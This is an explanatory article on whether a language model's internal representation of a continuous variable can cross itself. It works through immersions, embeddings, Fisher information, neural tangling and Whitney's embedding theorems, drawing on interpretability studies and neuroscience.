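# Can a model's representation of a continuous variable cross itself? Immersions, embeddings and Whitney's theorem

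## What does it mean for a model to represent a continuous variable as a curve or surface?

A neural network turns an input into an output by computing long lists of numbers, one after another. Some of the quantities it tracks are continuous or nearly so, such as the date in a news story or the number of characters since the last line break. When researchers plot a network's internal numbers for many values of such a quantity, the points often fall along a recognisable shape. Years form a bent line, days of the year form a closed loop, and the positions of stars form something close to a sphere. The study of these shapes is part of interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out how trained networks compute their outputs. It takes much of its vocabulary from differential topology, the mathematics of smooth shapes.

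Such a curve or surface can pass through the same point twice. If it does, two different values of the variable share one internal state, and the network might confuse them.

### Activations, layers and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a series of layers. After each layer, the network holds a list of numbers for every token. Each number is called an activation, and the whole list is called the activation vector. This vector is a point in activation space, which has as many dimensions as the list has entries. Activation space has 4,096 dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta that several of the studies below use. The seven open models that Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) examined in *Sky sphere representation in language models* have between 36 and 94 layers.

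Nearly all current language models are transformers. In a transformer, each token's vector, updated from layer to layer, is called the residual stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe it as a running sum. It starts as a vector that depends only on the token, and each layer takes a linear projection of the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back in. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) explains the two types of layer: attention layers move information between tokens, and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process each token separately. An attention layer consists of several parallel attention heads, each of which copies information from one token's stream to another's. A head works in a small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, whereas the stream of a large model can have tens of thousands, so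 the head receives only a low-dimensional projection of the full vector.

To find out whether a layer encodes a quantity, researchers fit a linear probe on some inputs and test it on others. The probe is a regression that predicts the quantity from the layer's activation vector, or a logistic classifier if the quantity is a category. Researchers usually fit a separate probe for each layer, as in *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026), to see at which layer the information becomes available.

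A linear probe can accurately predict a variable even when the activations that represent it lie on a curve. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, determines where to break lines in text of fixed width. A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 predicts the number of characters in the current line with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. Yet the activations for successive counts follow a twisting curve. Similarly, a linear probe that reads only the first coordinate of a point on the parabola (*z*, *z*²) recovers *z* exactly.

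### The representation map and its scatter

Write *Z* for the set of values that the variable can take. For a character count *Z* is an interval. For the day of the year it is a circle, because 31 December sits next to 1 January, and for directions in the sky it is a sphere. Now fix a layer and a token position, run the model on many prompts that share the value *z*, and average the activation vectors. The function that sends each value to its average is the representation map:

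φ(*z*) = E[*x* | *z*]

Here *x* is the activation vector and E[*x* | *z*] is its mean over prompts with value *z*. As *z* runs through *Z*, the point φ(*z*) traces out a shape. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) gives the basic cases: an interval produces a curve, a circle produces a loop and a rectangle produces a sheet. Each of the resulting shapes may bend and twist.

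Published studies build this average in slightly different ways. Gurnee and colleagues rewrapped a corpus of prose to many line widths and computed 150 mean vectors, one for each character count from 1 to 150. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) averages over questions with the same answer, so "two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" both contribute to the mean for Wednesday. Berdnikov and Liokumovich put each of 188 stars, constellations and other objects into 25 phrasings, and their plots show each object as a small cloud of points.

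The spread of that cloud, called the scatter, is the variation of *x* around φ(*z*) when *z* stays fixed and the rest of the input changes. Both the average and the scatter depend on the choice of prompts. The star prompts were all questions about what lies near an object in the night sky. When Berdnikov and Liokumovich replaced them with generic prompts about an object's temperature or the origin of its name, the sphere almost disappeared from the eight leading directions of variation. A representation map is therefore defined for a particular layer, token position and family of prompts, not for the model as a whole.

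Scatter has a direction as well as a size. In one experiment in *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026), the prompts named a weekday and one of 22 clock hours, and the variable of interest was the weekday. The hour dominated the leading direction of variation, but 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane in which the seven weekdays form a ring. Within that plane, changing the hour rotated the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring weekdays were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Whether scatter blurs two values therefore depends on the readout, meaning whatever later component extracts information from the activation. A readout confined to the weekday plane would barely be affected by the hour.

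### Manifolds, and why the smooth map is an idealisation

Mathematicians call these curves and surfaces manifolds. A smooth manifold of dimension *n* is a shape that looks like flat *n*-dimensional space near each of its points, with no corners or cusps. A circle and a sphere have no boundary. An interval is a manifold with boundary, because it looks like half a line near each of its two end points. A disc is also a manifold with boundary, and its boundary is its rim.

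A shape in ordinary space is compact if it is bounded, meaning it does not extend to infinity, and closed, meaning it includes its own edges. The interval from 1 to 150, including both ends, is compact. The whole number line is not, and neither is an interval with one end missing. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) assumes compactness throughout. This restricts little in practice, since any real study tests a limited range of values. The assumption rules out cases such as a curve whose open end approaches an earlier point on the curve without reaching it.

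Smoothness is a bigger assumption. Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) note in *How to track your tangent space* that a language model's input is a string of tokens from a finite, discrete set. A prompt of limited length can therefore express only finitely many values. Researchers have only 150 averages, or seven, and draw the curve afterwards. Wurgaft and colleagues fit cubic splines, which are smooth curves built from pieces of cubic polynomials, through the averages. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) concede in a footnote that the word "manifold" is "partly convention" and "partly hope", and adopt the strict definition as a working assumption.

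The idealisation of a continuous curve fits character counts well. Probes that Gurnee and colleagues trained to recover the count have a root mean squared error of 5, so 41, 42 and 43 are hard to tell apart. It fits weekdays less well, because Gupta and colleagues find evidence for seven separate states with little in between.

### Three meanings of "dimension"

A bent wire in a room has intrinsic dimension 1, because one number, the distance from one end, is enough to specify a position on it. The ambient dimension is 3, the dimension of the room. The span dimension is the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the wire. A bent wire lying on a tabletop has span dimension 2, however much it curves. If part of it also rises off the table, the span dimension is 3. Only a straight wire has span dimension 1.

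The span dimension is at least the intrinsic dimension *n* and at most the ambient dimension *m*. A finite sample also limits it. For example, seven weekday averages always fit in a flat six-dimensional subspace, for any model.

Papers use different names for the span dimension, which causes confusion. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, draw the same distinction for brain recordings, contrasting a flat ring that needs two dimensions with a warped ring that needs three or more. They call the span dimension the "embedding dimension", while Gurnee and colleagues call it "extrinsic" and Bhalla and colleagues at one point call it "ambient". "Embedding" is the worst of the three here, because topologists use it for a map that never crosses itself and engineers use it for a vector that represents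 a token or text.

The ambient dimension also depends on which component reads the representation. It is 4,096 for the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B, but 64 for an attention head that reads a 64-dimensional projection of that stream. Projecting to fewer dimensions can create crossings, just as a wire that does not cross itself can cast a two-dimensional shadow that does.

Measured activations are noisy and never lie exactly in a small flat subspace, so researchers estimate the span dimension with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on, and computes the share of the total variance that each direction accounts for. The estimate is the number of these directions, or components, needed to reach a threshold share of the variance, which Jazayeri and Ostojic say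 is commonly 80%. For the 150 character-count averages, Gurnee and colleagues find that six components capture 95%, so the number six depends on the threshold as well as the curve. The estimate also depends on whether PCA is run on the averages, which describes the curve, or on all the activations, which mixes in the scatter.

Nearly all the pictures in this literature show only the first two or three components, so they leave out any structure in the rest. Joshua Engels and colleagues showed the weekdays and months in Mistral 7B as rough circles in two components. Modell and colleagues later added the third and found that the loops also rise and fall along it. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah warned against treating the later components as noise, since they may be essential to the distances between points.

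A curve that crosses itself in a two-dimensional plot may have no crossings in the full space, because projection can send separate points to the same place. But any crossing in the full space also appears in the plot, since projection sends each point to only one place. A curve with no crossings in the plot therefore has none in the full space.

### Several variables in one vector

The activation vector for a token has to carry many things at once: the date, say, along with the language and the position in the line. Superposition is the hypothesis that their representations add up. In the form that Modell gives it,

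*x* = φ₁(*z*₁) + φ₂(*z*₂) + … + φₖ(*z*ₖ) + η(ξ)

where *z*₁ to *z*ₖ are the values of *k* variables, ξ is everything else about the input, and η(ξ) is its contribution. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, use the word more narrowly, for a network that stores more features than it has dimensions. They showed that small networks trained on artificial data do this when each feature is seldom active. The directions of the features then no longer all stand at right angles: at first some features form pairs that point in exactly opposite directions, and other arrangements appear as the network stores more of them. The price is interference, because an active feature disturbs the reading of any other whose direction is not perpendicular to its own. Modell's version requires only the addition.

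Addition also makes the averages meaningful. Suppose the variable *z* is statistically independent of the rest of the input. Averaging over prompts that share *z* then turns everything else into a constant vector *c*, so E[*x* | *z*] = φ₁(*z*) + *c*. The measured curve is the true curve shifted by *c*, and a shift neither creates nor removes a crossing. Independence can easily fail in natural text. Dates in late December often appear with mentions of Christmas, for example, so the contribution from the rest of the input varies with the date instead of averaging to a constant. Using fixed templates, such as the same 25 sentences for every star, partly solves this problem.

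### Can two values land on the same point?

Defining φ as an average allows φ(*a*) = φ(*b*) for two different values *a* and *b*. Some of the theory excludes this by assumption. Modell says that a map represents a concept only if it is one-to-one, and Modell and colleagues adopt a continuous one-to-one correspondence as their first hypothesis. This assumption is reasonable for studying distances along the curve, but trained networks may not satisfy it.

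If superposition holds exactly and the curve crosses itself at the values *a* and *b*, then both values produce the same vector *x* whenever the rest of the input is the same. Any later computation on that vector alone, linear or not, returns the same result for both. For example, if the curve of character counts crossed itself at 40 and 110, a readout of that vector alone could not distinguish a line of 40 characters from one of 110.

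If the clouds of activations for two values don't coincide exactly, less information may be lost. Two values can have the same average activation but differently shaped clouds. For example, one might put its activations at +1 and −1 in equal numbers, and the other might put them all at 0. A linear readout gives the same answer for both on average, but a nonlinear one can separate them. A crossing also describes only one place in the network, and attention heads in later layers may fetch the lost information again from other tokens.

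A crossing also differs from ordinary imprecision. The scatter makes some small errors unavoidable, such as mistaking 40 characters for 43, but a crossing merges values that are far apart. A near-crossing does the same in practice, because two stretches of the curve that represent very different values pass so close together that their scatter overlaps. A good linear probe is some evidence against both, since it gives the same prediction for two values at the same point and must then be badly wrong about at least one of them. But a probe can have a high average score and still predict badly on a short stretch of the curve, and many curved representations have no good linear probe. A smooth curve can also cross itself. For example, a figure eight is a smooth closed curve that passes through its centre twice.

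## What separates an immersion from an embedding?

In topology, a figure eight is an immersion but not an embedding. Roughly, an immersion keeps neighbouring values apart, while an embedding keeps all values apart. Calculus at one value at a time is enough to test for an immersion, but testing for an embedding requires comparing values from anywhere in the range. A representation can therefore pass every local test and still map two distant values to the same point.

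### Definitions through the derivative

For a variable whose values lie along a line or a circle, the representation map in coordinates is φ(*z*) = (φ₁(*z*), …, φₘ(*z*)), where *m* is the ambient dimension. The derivative φ′(*z*) = (φ₁′(*z*), …, φₘ′(*z*)) is the velocity of the activation as *z* increases at a steady rate. A smooth map is an immersion if φ′(*z*) ≠ 0 for every *z*, using the one-sided derivative at the ends of an interval.

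If the velocity φ′(*z*₀) is not zero, φ maps values close to *z*₀ to distinct points. At least one coordinate φᵢ has a non-zero derivative at *z*₀. Because φ is smooth, that derivative is continuous, so it keeps its sign for all *z* close enough to *z*₀, and φᵢ is strictly increasing or strictly decreasing there. Any two different values in that neighbourhood therefore map to points that differ in coordinate *i*. The argument does not cover values outside the neighbourhood.

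With *n* variables, or one variable of intrinsic dimension *n*, there are *n* partial derivatives, each a vector with *m* entries. Placed side by side, they form an *m* × *n* matrix, Dφ(*z*). A small change *v* in the value moves the activation by approximately Dφ(*z*)*v*. The map is an immersion if this matrix has rank *n* at every *z*, which means that Dφ(*z*)*v* is zero only when *v* is zero. For a surface that represents hue and brightness, changing the hue must move the activation along a different line from changing the brightness. Rank *n* is possible only if *m* is at least *n*.

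An embedding is an immersion that meets two further conditions:

- The map is one-to-one, so φ(*a*) = φ(*b*) only when *a* = *b*.
- The inverse, which leads from points on the curve or surface back to values, is continuous. If the points φ(*a*₁), φ(*a*₂), … approach φ(*a*), then the values *a*₁, *a*₂, … approach *a*.

Some authors define an immersion without using the derivative. In the lecture notes *Geometry and Topology II* (2005), an immersion is any continuous map that is one-to-one near each point, which allows curves with corners and cusps. The stricter definition matters here because the derivative measures how well a readout can separate neighbouring values.

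Both definitions apply to the map, not to the shape it traces. The map *t* ↦ (cos 2*t*, sin 2*t*) wraps a circle twice around itself at constant speed, so it is an immersion. It is not an embedding, because *t* and *t* + π always land on the same point. If *t* represented the day of the year, 1 January and 2 July would share an activation, as would every other pair of dates half a year apart. A plot without date labels would not reveal this overlap, because the image is an ordinary circle.

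### Folds and cusps

The map *t* ↦ *t*² folds the interval from −1 to 1 into a line. As *t* increases, the activation moves from 1 down to 0, then back to 1 along the same path. The derivative, 2*t*, is zero at *t* = 0, so the activation barely changes near that point. For example, the activations for 0 and 0.1 are only 0.01 apart. The fold also gives *t* and −*t* the same activation.

*Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021), a review of how brain activity encodes stimuli, describes a neuron that fires most for an edge at one preferred orientation. The neuron may respond equally to two edges tilted away from that orientation by the same angle in opposite directions. One number is never enough for an immersion of a circular variable, because a smooth real-valued function on a circle has a highest and a lowest value, and its derivative is zero at both.

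The derivative can also vanish when no two values map to the same point. Dwivedi's *Differential Geometry* gives the example *t* ↦ (*t*³, 0). The map is one-to-one, and its inverse, the cube root, is continuous. But the derivative (3*t*², 0) is zero at *t* = 0, so the map is not an immersion. The values −0.1 and 0.1 map to points 0.002 apart, whereas 0.9 and 1.1, which are also 0.2 apart, map to points 0.602 apart. The problem isn't visible in the shape of the image, which is a straight line.

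A cusp is visible in the curve's shape. The curve *t* ↦ (*t*², *t*³) runs into the origin, stops and leaves in the opposite direction, forming a sharp point. Changing the speed of travel does not remove the stop, because a smoothly changing velocity cannot reverse direction at a point unless it is zero there.

Kriegeskorte and Wei's review also supplies a way to state the cost. Their tuning function for a population of neurons, the average response to each stimulus value θ, has the same definition as the representation map. Suppose each neuron adds independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. The Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely a response encodes small changes in a stimulus, is then the squared speed of the curve:

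*J*(θ) = ‖φ′(θ)‖²

The smallest change an observer can detect is at least *C*/√*J*(θ), where the constant *C* depends on how one defines "detect". As the speed falls to zero, this lower bound grows without limit. A readout near a cusp therefore confuses neighbouring values, but its errors are small, such as reading −0.1 as 0.1. A fold causes the same confusion near its turning point, and further out it also gives values that are far apart the same representation.

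### The figure eight in full

Let *t* run once round the circle, from 0 to 2π, and define

φ(*t*) = (cos *t*, sin 2*t*)

The derivative is φ′(*t*) = (−sin *t*, 2 cos 2*t*). Its first entry is zero only at *t* = 0 and *t* = π, where the second entry is 2. The derivative is therefore never zero, so φ is an immersion of the circle in the plane.

The map *t* ↦ (cos *t*, sin 2*t*) is not one-to-one, because it sends both *t* = π/2 and *t* = 3π/2 to the origin. This is the only crossing. If cos *a* = cos *b* for two different values on the circle, then *b* = −*a*, and sin 2*a* = sin 2*b* only if sin 2*a* = 0, which leaves just this pair. The velocity is (−1, −2) at the first value and (1, −2) at the second, so the two strands cross at an angle of about 53 degrees.

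The speed of this curve varies between about 0.70 and 2.24 and is highest at the crossing. The formula for Fisher information then implies that a small change in *t* is easiest to detect where the map sends two values half a circle apart to the same point. A local measure of precision therefore cannot reveal a crossing, and may even take its best value there.

Kriegeskorte and Wei make a related point with a simulation of two neurons and 30 evenly spaced stimuli. They bent the response curve from a straight line into a hairpin without changing its length. The Fisher information stayed the same for every stimulus, but the mutual information, which measures how much the response conveys about the stimulus across the whole range, fell as the two arms of the hairpin came close enough to confuse.

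In the plane, a small change to the figure eight moves the crossing but cannot remove it, because the strands cut across each other at an angle. A third coordinate can:

φ(*t*) = (cos *t*, sin 2*t*, ε sin *t*)

Now the map sends *t* = π/2 to (0, 0, ε) and *t* = 3π/2 to (0, 0, −ε), so the two points are 2ε apart. For any nonzero ε, the first and third coordinates determine cos *t* and sin *t*, and hence *t*, so the map is one-to-one. But a readout can distinguish the two points only if the gap between them is large compared with the scatter. Whitney's theorem gives the number of coordinates that is enough to remove crossings in general.

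The third coordinate is easy to overlook. If *t* is spread evenly round the circle, the three coordinates are uncorrelated and have variances 1/2, 1/2 and ε²/2. With ε = 0.3, the strands are 0.6 apart on a figure 2 units wide, yet the first two principal components hold 95.7% of the variance. A researcher who kept enough components to reach 95% would plot a figure eight, with a crossing that the full representation does not have.

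### One-to-one, but with a broken inverse

An immersion can be one-to-one and still fail to be an embedding. Dwivedi gives the example of the figure eight *t* ↦ (sin 2*t*, sin *t*) for *t* strictly between −π and π. The curve passes through the origin at *t* = 0. It would return there at −π and π, but the interval excludes both, so no two values of *t* map to the same point. As *t* approaches π, however, the curve approaches the origin, which is the image of *t* = 0, so the inverse is not continuous there.

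Cutting off the part of this curve before *t* = −π/2 leaves a loop with a tail, roughly an upside-down 6. The loop's open end approaches the point at *t* = 0 but never reaches it. A perfectly precise readout could therefore recover every value, but with any error, however small, it could not distinguish some values near π from 0.

The other standard example winds a line round a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Two angles specify a point on the torus, like the positions of a clock's two hands. Let one hand make *t* turns and the other α*t* turns, where α is irrational. Both hands keep moving, so the map is an immersion. If two different times *t*₁ and *t*₂ gave the same position, *t*₁ − *t*₂ and α(*t*₁ − *t*₂) would both be whole numbers. Then α would be a ratio of whole numbers, which is impossible, so the map is one-to-one.

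Yet the line repeatedly returns close to its starting point. Whenever *t* is a whole number *k*, the first hand is exactly where it started, and the second is off by a fraction of a turn equal to the distance from α*k* to the nearest whole number. If α is irrational, a suitable *k* makes this distance as small as one likes. With α = √2 and hands of length 1, the tip of the second hand is 0.18 from its starting point after 12 turns of the first, 0.032 after 70 and 0.0054 after 408. If a network represented an ever-growing count using only two such periodic signals, every count would have its own state, but some very different counts would have almost identical states.

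### Why a compact range rules this out

Neither example can occur when the variable's set of values is compact, because every one-to-one immersion of a compact set is an embedding.

If *Z* is compact and φ is continuous and one-to-one, then the inverse of φ is continuous on the image of φ. To prove this, suppose that the points φ(*a*₁), φ(*a*₂), … approach φ(*a*) but the values *a*₁, *a*₂, … do not approach *a*. Then infinitely many of these values stay at least some fixed distance from *a*. Because *Z* is compact, a subsequence of these converges to a value *b* in *Z*, and *b* differs from *a*. By continuity, the images of the subsequence approach φ(*b*). They also approach φ(*a*), so φ(*a*) = φ(*b*), which contradicts the assumption that φ is one-to-one.

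nLab's *embedding of differentiable manifolds* reaches the same conclusion from a more general fact: a continuous map from a compact space to a Euclidean space sends closed sets to closed sets.

Compactness also provides a margin for error. If φ is one-to-one, the distance between the images of two values that differ by at least some fixed δ > 0 is never zero. This distance is a continuous function of the pair, and the set of such pairs is compact, so the distance has a smallest value *g*, which is positive but may be small. If the error in the activation is less than *g*/2, the nearest point on the curve belongs to a value less than δ from the true one. The upside-down six and the winding line have no such margin.

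Most variables that researchers study, including days of the year, directions in the sky and character counts, have compact ranges. A representation of such a variable can fail to be an embedding only if its derivative loses rank somewhere or it crosses itself.

Modell defines time as the entire number line but fits his probe to songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. The compactness argument covers only those 70 years. On the whole line there may be no margin, even if the map is an embedding. If the activations for the years 1, 2, 3 and so on all stay within a bounded region, infinitely many of them must cluster around some point, so there are years arbitrarily far apart whose activations are arbitrarily close.

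### Two neurons that cross and a third that separates them

In a box on what they call neural response manifolds, Kriegeskorte and Wei draw the same picture for neurons. They start with two neurons whose responses to an edge's orientation are sine waves. When the waves are 90 degrees out of phase, plotting one response against the other gives a circle. As the phase difference grows, the circle flattens into an ellipse. At 180 degrees it would collapse into a line segment with a fold at each end, because one response would be the mirror image of the other.

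Other pairs of tuning curves make the joint response cross itself. Near the crossing, the set of responses is no longer a manifold, because removing a point from a short stretch of line leaves two pieces, while removing a crossing point leaves at least four (*Immersions and Embeddings*, 2002). Kriegeskorte and Wei then remove the crossing by adding a third neuron whose response differs between the two strands. The figure eight above works the same way if cos *t* and sin 2*t* are the responses of two neurons, measured from their averages, and ε sin *t* is the response of the third.

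Their drawings are only illustrations, but similar shapes occur in measured brain activity. The Simons Foundation's *Untangling Neurons* (2017) reports on work by Mark Churchland, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, on the motor cortex, the brain area that directs movement. This area largely generates its own activity, so its state at one moment determines its state at the next. If that activity followed a flat figure eight, the state at the crossing would have to lead to two different next states. Churchland proposes that the network adds a pattern of activity that lifts the two strands apart, giving a shape like the rim of a Pringles crisp.

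Russo and colleagues (2018), in *Motor Cortex Embeds Muscle-like Commands in an Untangled Population Response*, tested the idea on recordings from monkeys turning a hand pedal. They measured "tangling", which is high when two similar states are about to change in very different ways:

*Q*(*t*) = max over *t*′ of ‖*x*′(*t*) − *x*′(*t*′)‖² / (‖*x*(*t*) − *x*(*t*′)‖² + *c*)

Here *x*(*t*) is the state at time *t*, *x*′(*t*) is its velocity, and *c* is a small constant that prevents division by zero. For the two strands at the centre of the flat figure eight, the ratio is 4/*c*, which is very large. Adding the third coordinate reduces it to 4/(4ε² + *c*). In the experiment, muscle activity often became highly tangled, but motor cortex activity did not. *An emerging view of neural geometry in motor cortex supports high-performance decoding* reports that the paths for forward and backward pedalling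 seem to overlap in the two leading dimensions, but are well apart at every apparent crossing when further dimensions are included.

This evidence concerns one kind of variable, the stage of a movement, in a network that needs its present state to produce the next one. Churchland found no such avoidance in the visual cortex, where the incoming image determines what happens next. A crossing does no harm if no later computation has to distinguish the two values that meet there.

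### Direction of travel and context

The two strands of the figure eight leave the origin in different directions, but a readout can't use this difference to tell them apart at the origin unless the network also represents the direction. The readout receives a single activation vector, which is (0, 0) for both strands at that point.

Suppose the vector also contains the value that its first coordinate had a short time τ earlier. That value is

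cos(*t* − τ) = cos τ cos *t* + sin τ sin *t*

The first term is a multiple of a coordinate already in the vector. The second is the extra coordinate ε sin *t* from before, with ε = sin τ. Adding one remembered value therefore separates the strands by 2 sin τ. In *Attractor Reconstruction I*, Sauer (2006) describes the general technique of using past measurements as extra coordinates to reconstruct the state of a changing system. He also shows that it can fail on a repeating cycle if the delay is half the period. Here that delay is τ = π, where sin τ is zero and the remembered value adds no new information.

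Context has to meet the same requirement. Suppose that a model's curve of character counts crossed itself at 40 and 110, and that the same vector also represented the width at which the text wraps. In text wrapped at 80 characters, a count of 110 cannot occur, so a readout that used both the count and the width could return 40. In text wrapped at 150 characters, both counts are possible, and the width would not distinguish them. Even at 80 characters, the readout could not tell the counts apart if the model represented the width only in a vector that the readout does not receive.

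## How many dimensions does Whitney's theorem say are enough?

For a curve or surface of intrinsic dimension *n*, almost every smooth map into 2*n* + 1 or more dimensions has no crossings. A map without crossings also always exists in 2*n* dimensions, but other maps can have crossings that no small change removes. For a curve, 2*n* + 1 is three and 2*n* is two. For a surface, they are five and four. Hassler Whitney published the 2*n* + 1 result in 1936 and the 2*n* result in 1944.

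### The theorems and their hypotheses

In the early 1930s mathematicians defined manifolds in two ways, either as subsets of ordinary space or abstractly, as sets of points covered by overlapping systems of coordinates. In *Differentiable Manifolds*, Whitney (1936) showed that the abstract definition includes no new manifolds, because every smooth *n*-manifold embeds in 2*n* + 1 dimensions. In *The Self-Intersections of a Smooth n-Manifold in 2n-Space*, Whitney (1944) lowered the number to 2*n*. Hirsch (1959), in *Immersions of Manifolds*, credits Whitney with a proof, also from 1944, that 2*n* − 1 dimensions are enough for an immersion.

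A property of maps is generic if almost every map has it, so that an arbitrarily small change gives it to any map that lacks it. With *m* as the ambient dimension, the exact results are:

- Every smooth *n*-manifold has an embedding in 2*n* dimensions.
- If *n* > 1, it also has an immersion in 2*n* − 1 dimensions. The circle is the reason for excluding *n* = 1, since one number is never enough to immerse it.
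- If *Z* is a compact smooth *n*-manifold and *m* ≥ 2*n* + 1, a generic smooth map from *Z* into *m* dimensions is an embedding.
- If *m* ≥ 2*n*, a generic smooth map from *Z* into *m* dimensions is an immersion.

The lecture notes *Lecture 9* add that the embedding and immersion theorems hold for manifolds with boundary, which brings in intervals and discs.

Karl Menger and Georg Nöbeling found a version of the theorem that gives the same number, 2*n* + 1, without requiring smoothness. It applies to any compact metric space of covering dimension *n*. Covering dimension extends dimension to shapes with corners and branches. It is the smallest *n* such that arbitrarily small open sets can cover the space with no point in more than *n* + 1 of them. A generic continuous map from such a space into 2*n* + 1 dimensions is one-to-one. Because the space is compact, the map is then a topological embedding,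 which requires no derivative.

Manifolds of dimension *n* are sure to fit in 2*n* dimensions, but shapes with branches may need one more. Penrose, Whitehead and Zeeman (1961), in *Imbedding of Manifolds in Euclidean Space*, point out that 2*n* + 1 is the smallest number of dimensions that is always enough for *n*-dimensional shapes built by gluing together segments, triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts. For *n* = 1, the standard example is five points, each joined to all the others by a segment. This network fits in three dimensions, but it can't be drawn in the plane without a crossing.

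Dogariu's *MAT 526* (2023) states a third version, due to Ricardo Mañé, that is closest to what a linear readout does. If a compact set in Euclidean space has box-counting dimension at most *n*, almost every linear map into 2*n* + 1 dimensions is one-to-one on it. A finite set has dimension 0, so almost any single linear readout gives the averages for the seven days of the week seven different values. A continuous curve can therefore cross itself even when no two of the sampled averages coincide.

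### The proof by projection

*Lecture 9* gives a short, complete proof of the 2*n* + 1 theorem. The proof starts with an embedding in some large number of dimensions *K* and removes the extra dimensions one at a time.

A compact manifold always has such an embedding. Cover it with finitely many patches, each with its own *n* coordinates. Multiply each patch's coordinates by a smooth weight that fades to zero towards the patch's edge, and list all the weighted coordinates together with the weights. If two points have the same list, some weight is non-zero for both, so they lie in the same patch, have the same coordinates there, and are therefore the same point. A similar check on the derivative shows that the map is an immersion. With *k* patches, this takes *K* = *k*(*n* + 1) dimensions.

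Now choose a direction *u* and project along it, which leaves *K* − 1 dimensions. The projection can spoil the embedding in two ways:

- It sends φ(*a*) and φ(*b*) to the same point exactly when the secant, the straight line through them, is parallel to *u*.
- It makes the derivative lose rank exactly when *u* is parallel to a tangent of the curve or surface.

The secant directions this rules out form a family of dimension at most 2*n*, because specifying a secant takes two values, *a* and *b*, with *n* numbers each. Specifying a tangent direction takes 2*n* − 1 numbers, *n* for the point and *n* − 1 for the direction within the tangent space there. All the directions in *K*-dimensional space form a family of dimension *K* − 1, just as two numbers, latitude and longitude, specify a direction in ordinary three-dimensional space.

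If *K* > 2*n* + 1, the space of directions has *K* − 1 > 2*n* dimensions, and neither family is large enough to fill it. The simplest case of Sard's theorem is that a smooth map from a manifold to one of higher dimension covers only a set of measure zero, so a direction picked at random avoids both families with probability 1. Projecting along that direction gives an embedding in *K* − 1 dimensions. Repeating the argument brings the number of dimensions down to 2*n* + 1.

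*Whitney's Theorem, Triangular Sets and Probabilistic Descent on Manifolds* (Dreisigmeyer, 2018) gives the example of a string in 100 dimensions, which does not cross itself when projected to a random three-dimensional subspace. The same holds for a curve in Llama 3.1 8B's 4,096-dimensional residual stream, provided that the original curve does not cross itself.

The measure-zero step needs smoothness, because a curve that is only continuous can fill a square. Bogataya, Bogatyi and Valov (2010) proved a counterpart for continuous maps in *Embeddings of Finite-Dimensional Compacta in Euclidean Spaces*. For a generic continuous map of an *n*-dimensional compact metric space into *m* ≥ 2*n* + 1 dimensions, the lines that meet the image at least twice form a family of dimension at most 2*n*.

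For a non-compact manifold, the projections give only a one-to-one immersion, whose inverse may not be continuous. *Lecture 9* fixes this by adding a coordinate that grows without limit towards the manifold's open ends and then projecting once more. The added coordinate keeps an open end from approaching another part of the manifold.

### Why the argument stops at 2*n* + 1

One more projection, from 2*n* + 1 to 2*n* dimensions, still avoids the tangent directions, so the result is an immersion. But the set of secant directions now has the same dimension as the space of all directions and can fill much of it.

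The lifted figure eight with ε = 1 shows how large this part can be. The curve is (cos *t*, sin 2*t*, sin *t*). Seen along the third axis, it is a figure eight, and seen along the second, it is a plain circle. Write *s* = (*a* + *b*)/2 and *d* = (*a* − *b*)/2. By the usual identities for differences of sines and cosines, the secant through φ(*a*) and φ(*b*) is parallel to

(−sin *s*, 2 cos 2*s* cos *d*, cos *s*)

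The first and third entries give a compass bearing, and the second gives the steepness. For each bearing, the steepness takes every value between −2|cos 2*s*| and 2|cos 2*s*| as *d* varies. Averaged over all bearings, the secants cover (2/π) arctan 2, or about 70%, of the sphere of directions. Projecting this curve to the plane along a random direction therefore produces a crossing about 70% of the time, although the curve itself has none.

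### The dimension of the crossings

The same kind of count predicts what happens in any number of dimensions, and it covers arbitrary smooth maps as well as projections. Let *f* be any smooth map from a compact *n*-manifold *Z* into *m* dimensions, and let *g* be an embedding of *Z* in some *K* dimensions. Perturb *f* by adding a little of *g*:

*f*_A(*z*) = *f*(*z*) + *A* *g*(*z*)

where *A* is an *m* × *K* matrix of small numbers. For a given pair *a* ≠ *b*, the condition *f*_A(*a*) = *f*_A(*b*) consists of *m* equations for the entries of *A*. They are independent because *g*(*a*) − *g*(*b*) is not zero. The pair itself takes 2*n* numbers and the matrix *mK*, so the combinations of *a*, *b* and *A* that produce a crossing form a set of dimension 2*n* + *mK* − *m*.

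If *m* ≥ 2*n* + 1, this is less than *mK*, the dimension of the space of matrices, so almost every *A* produces no crossing at all. If *m* ≤ 2*n*, then for almost every *A* the crossings, if there are any, form a set of dimension

2*n* − *m*

The notes *1300Y Geometry and Topology* state the general theorem behind this step: almost every map in a suitable family intersects a given target in a set of the expected dimension.

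A generic curve can cross itself at isolated points in the plane but has no crossings in three dimensions. A generic surface can cross itself along curves in three dimensions and at isolated points in four, but has no crossings in five. The points where three values meet generically form a set of dimension 3*n* − 2*m*, so surfaces in three dimensions can have isolated triple points. When *m* = 2*n*, at most two values meet at any point.

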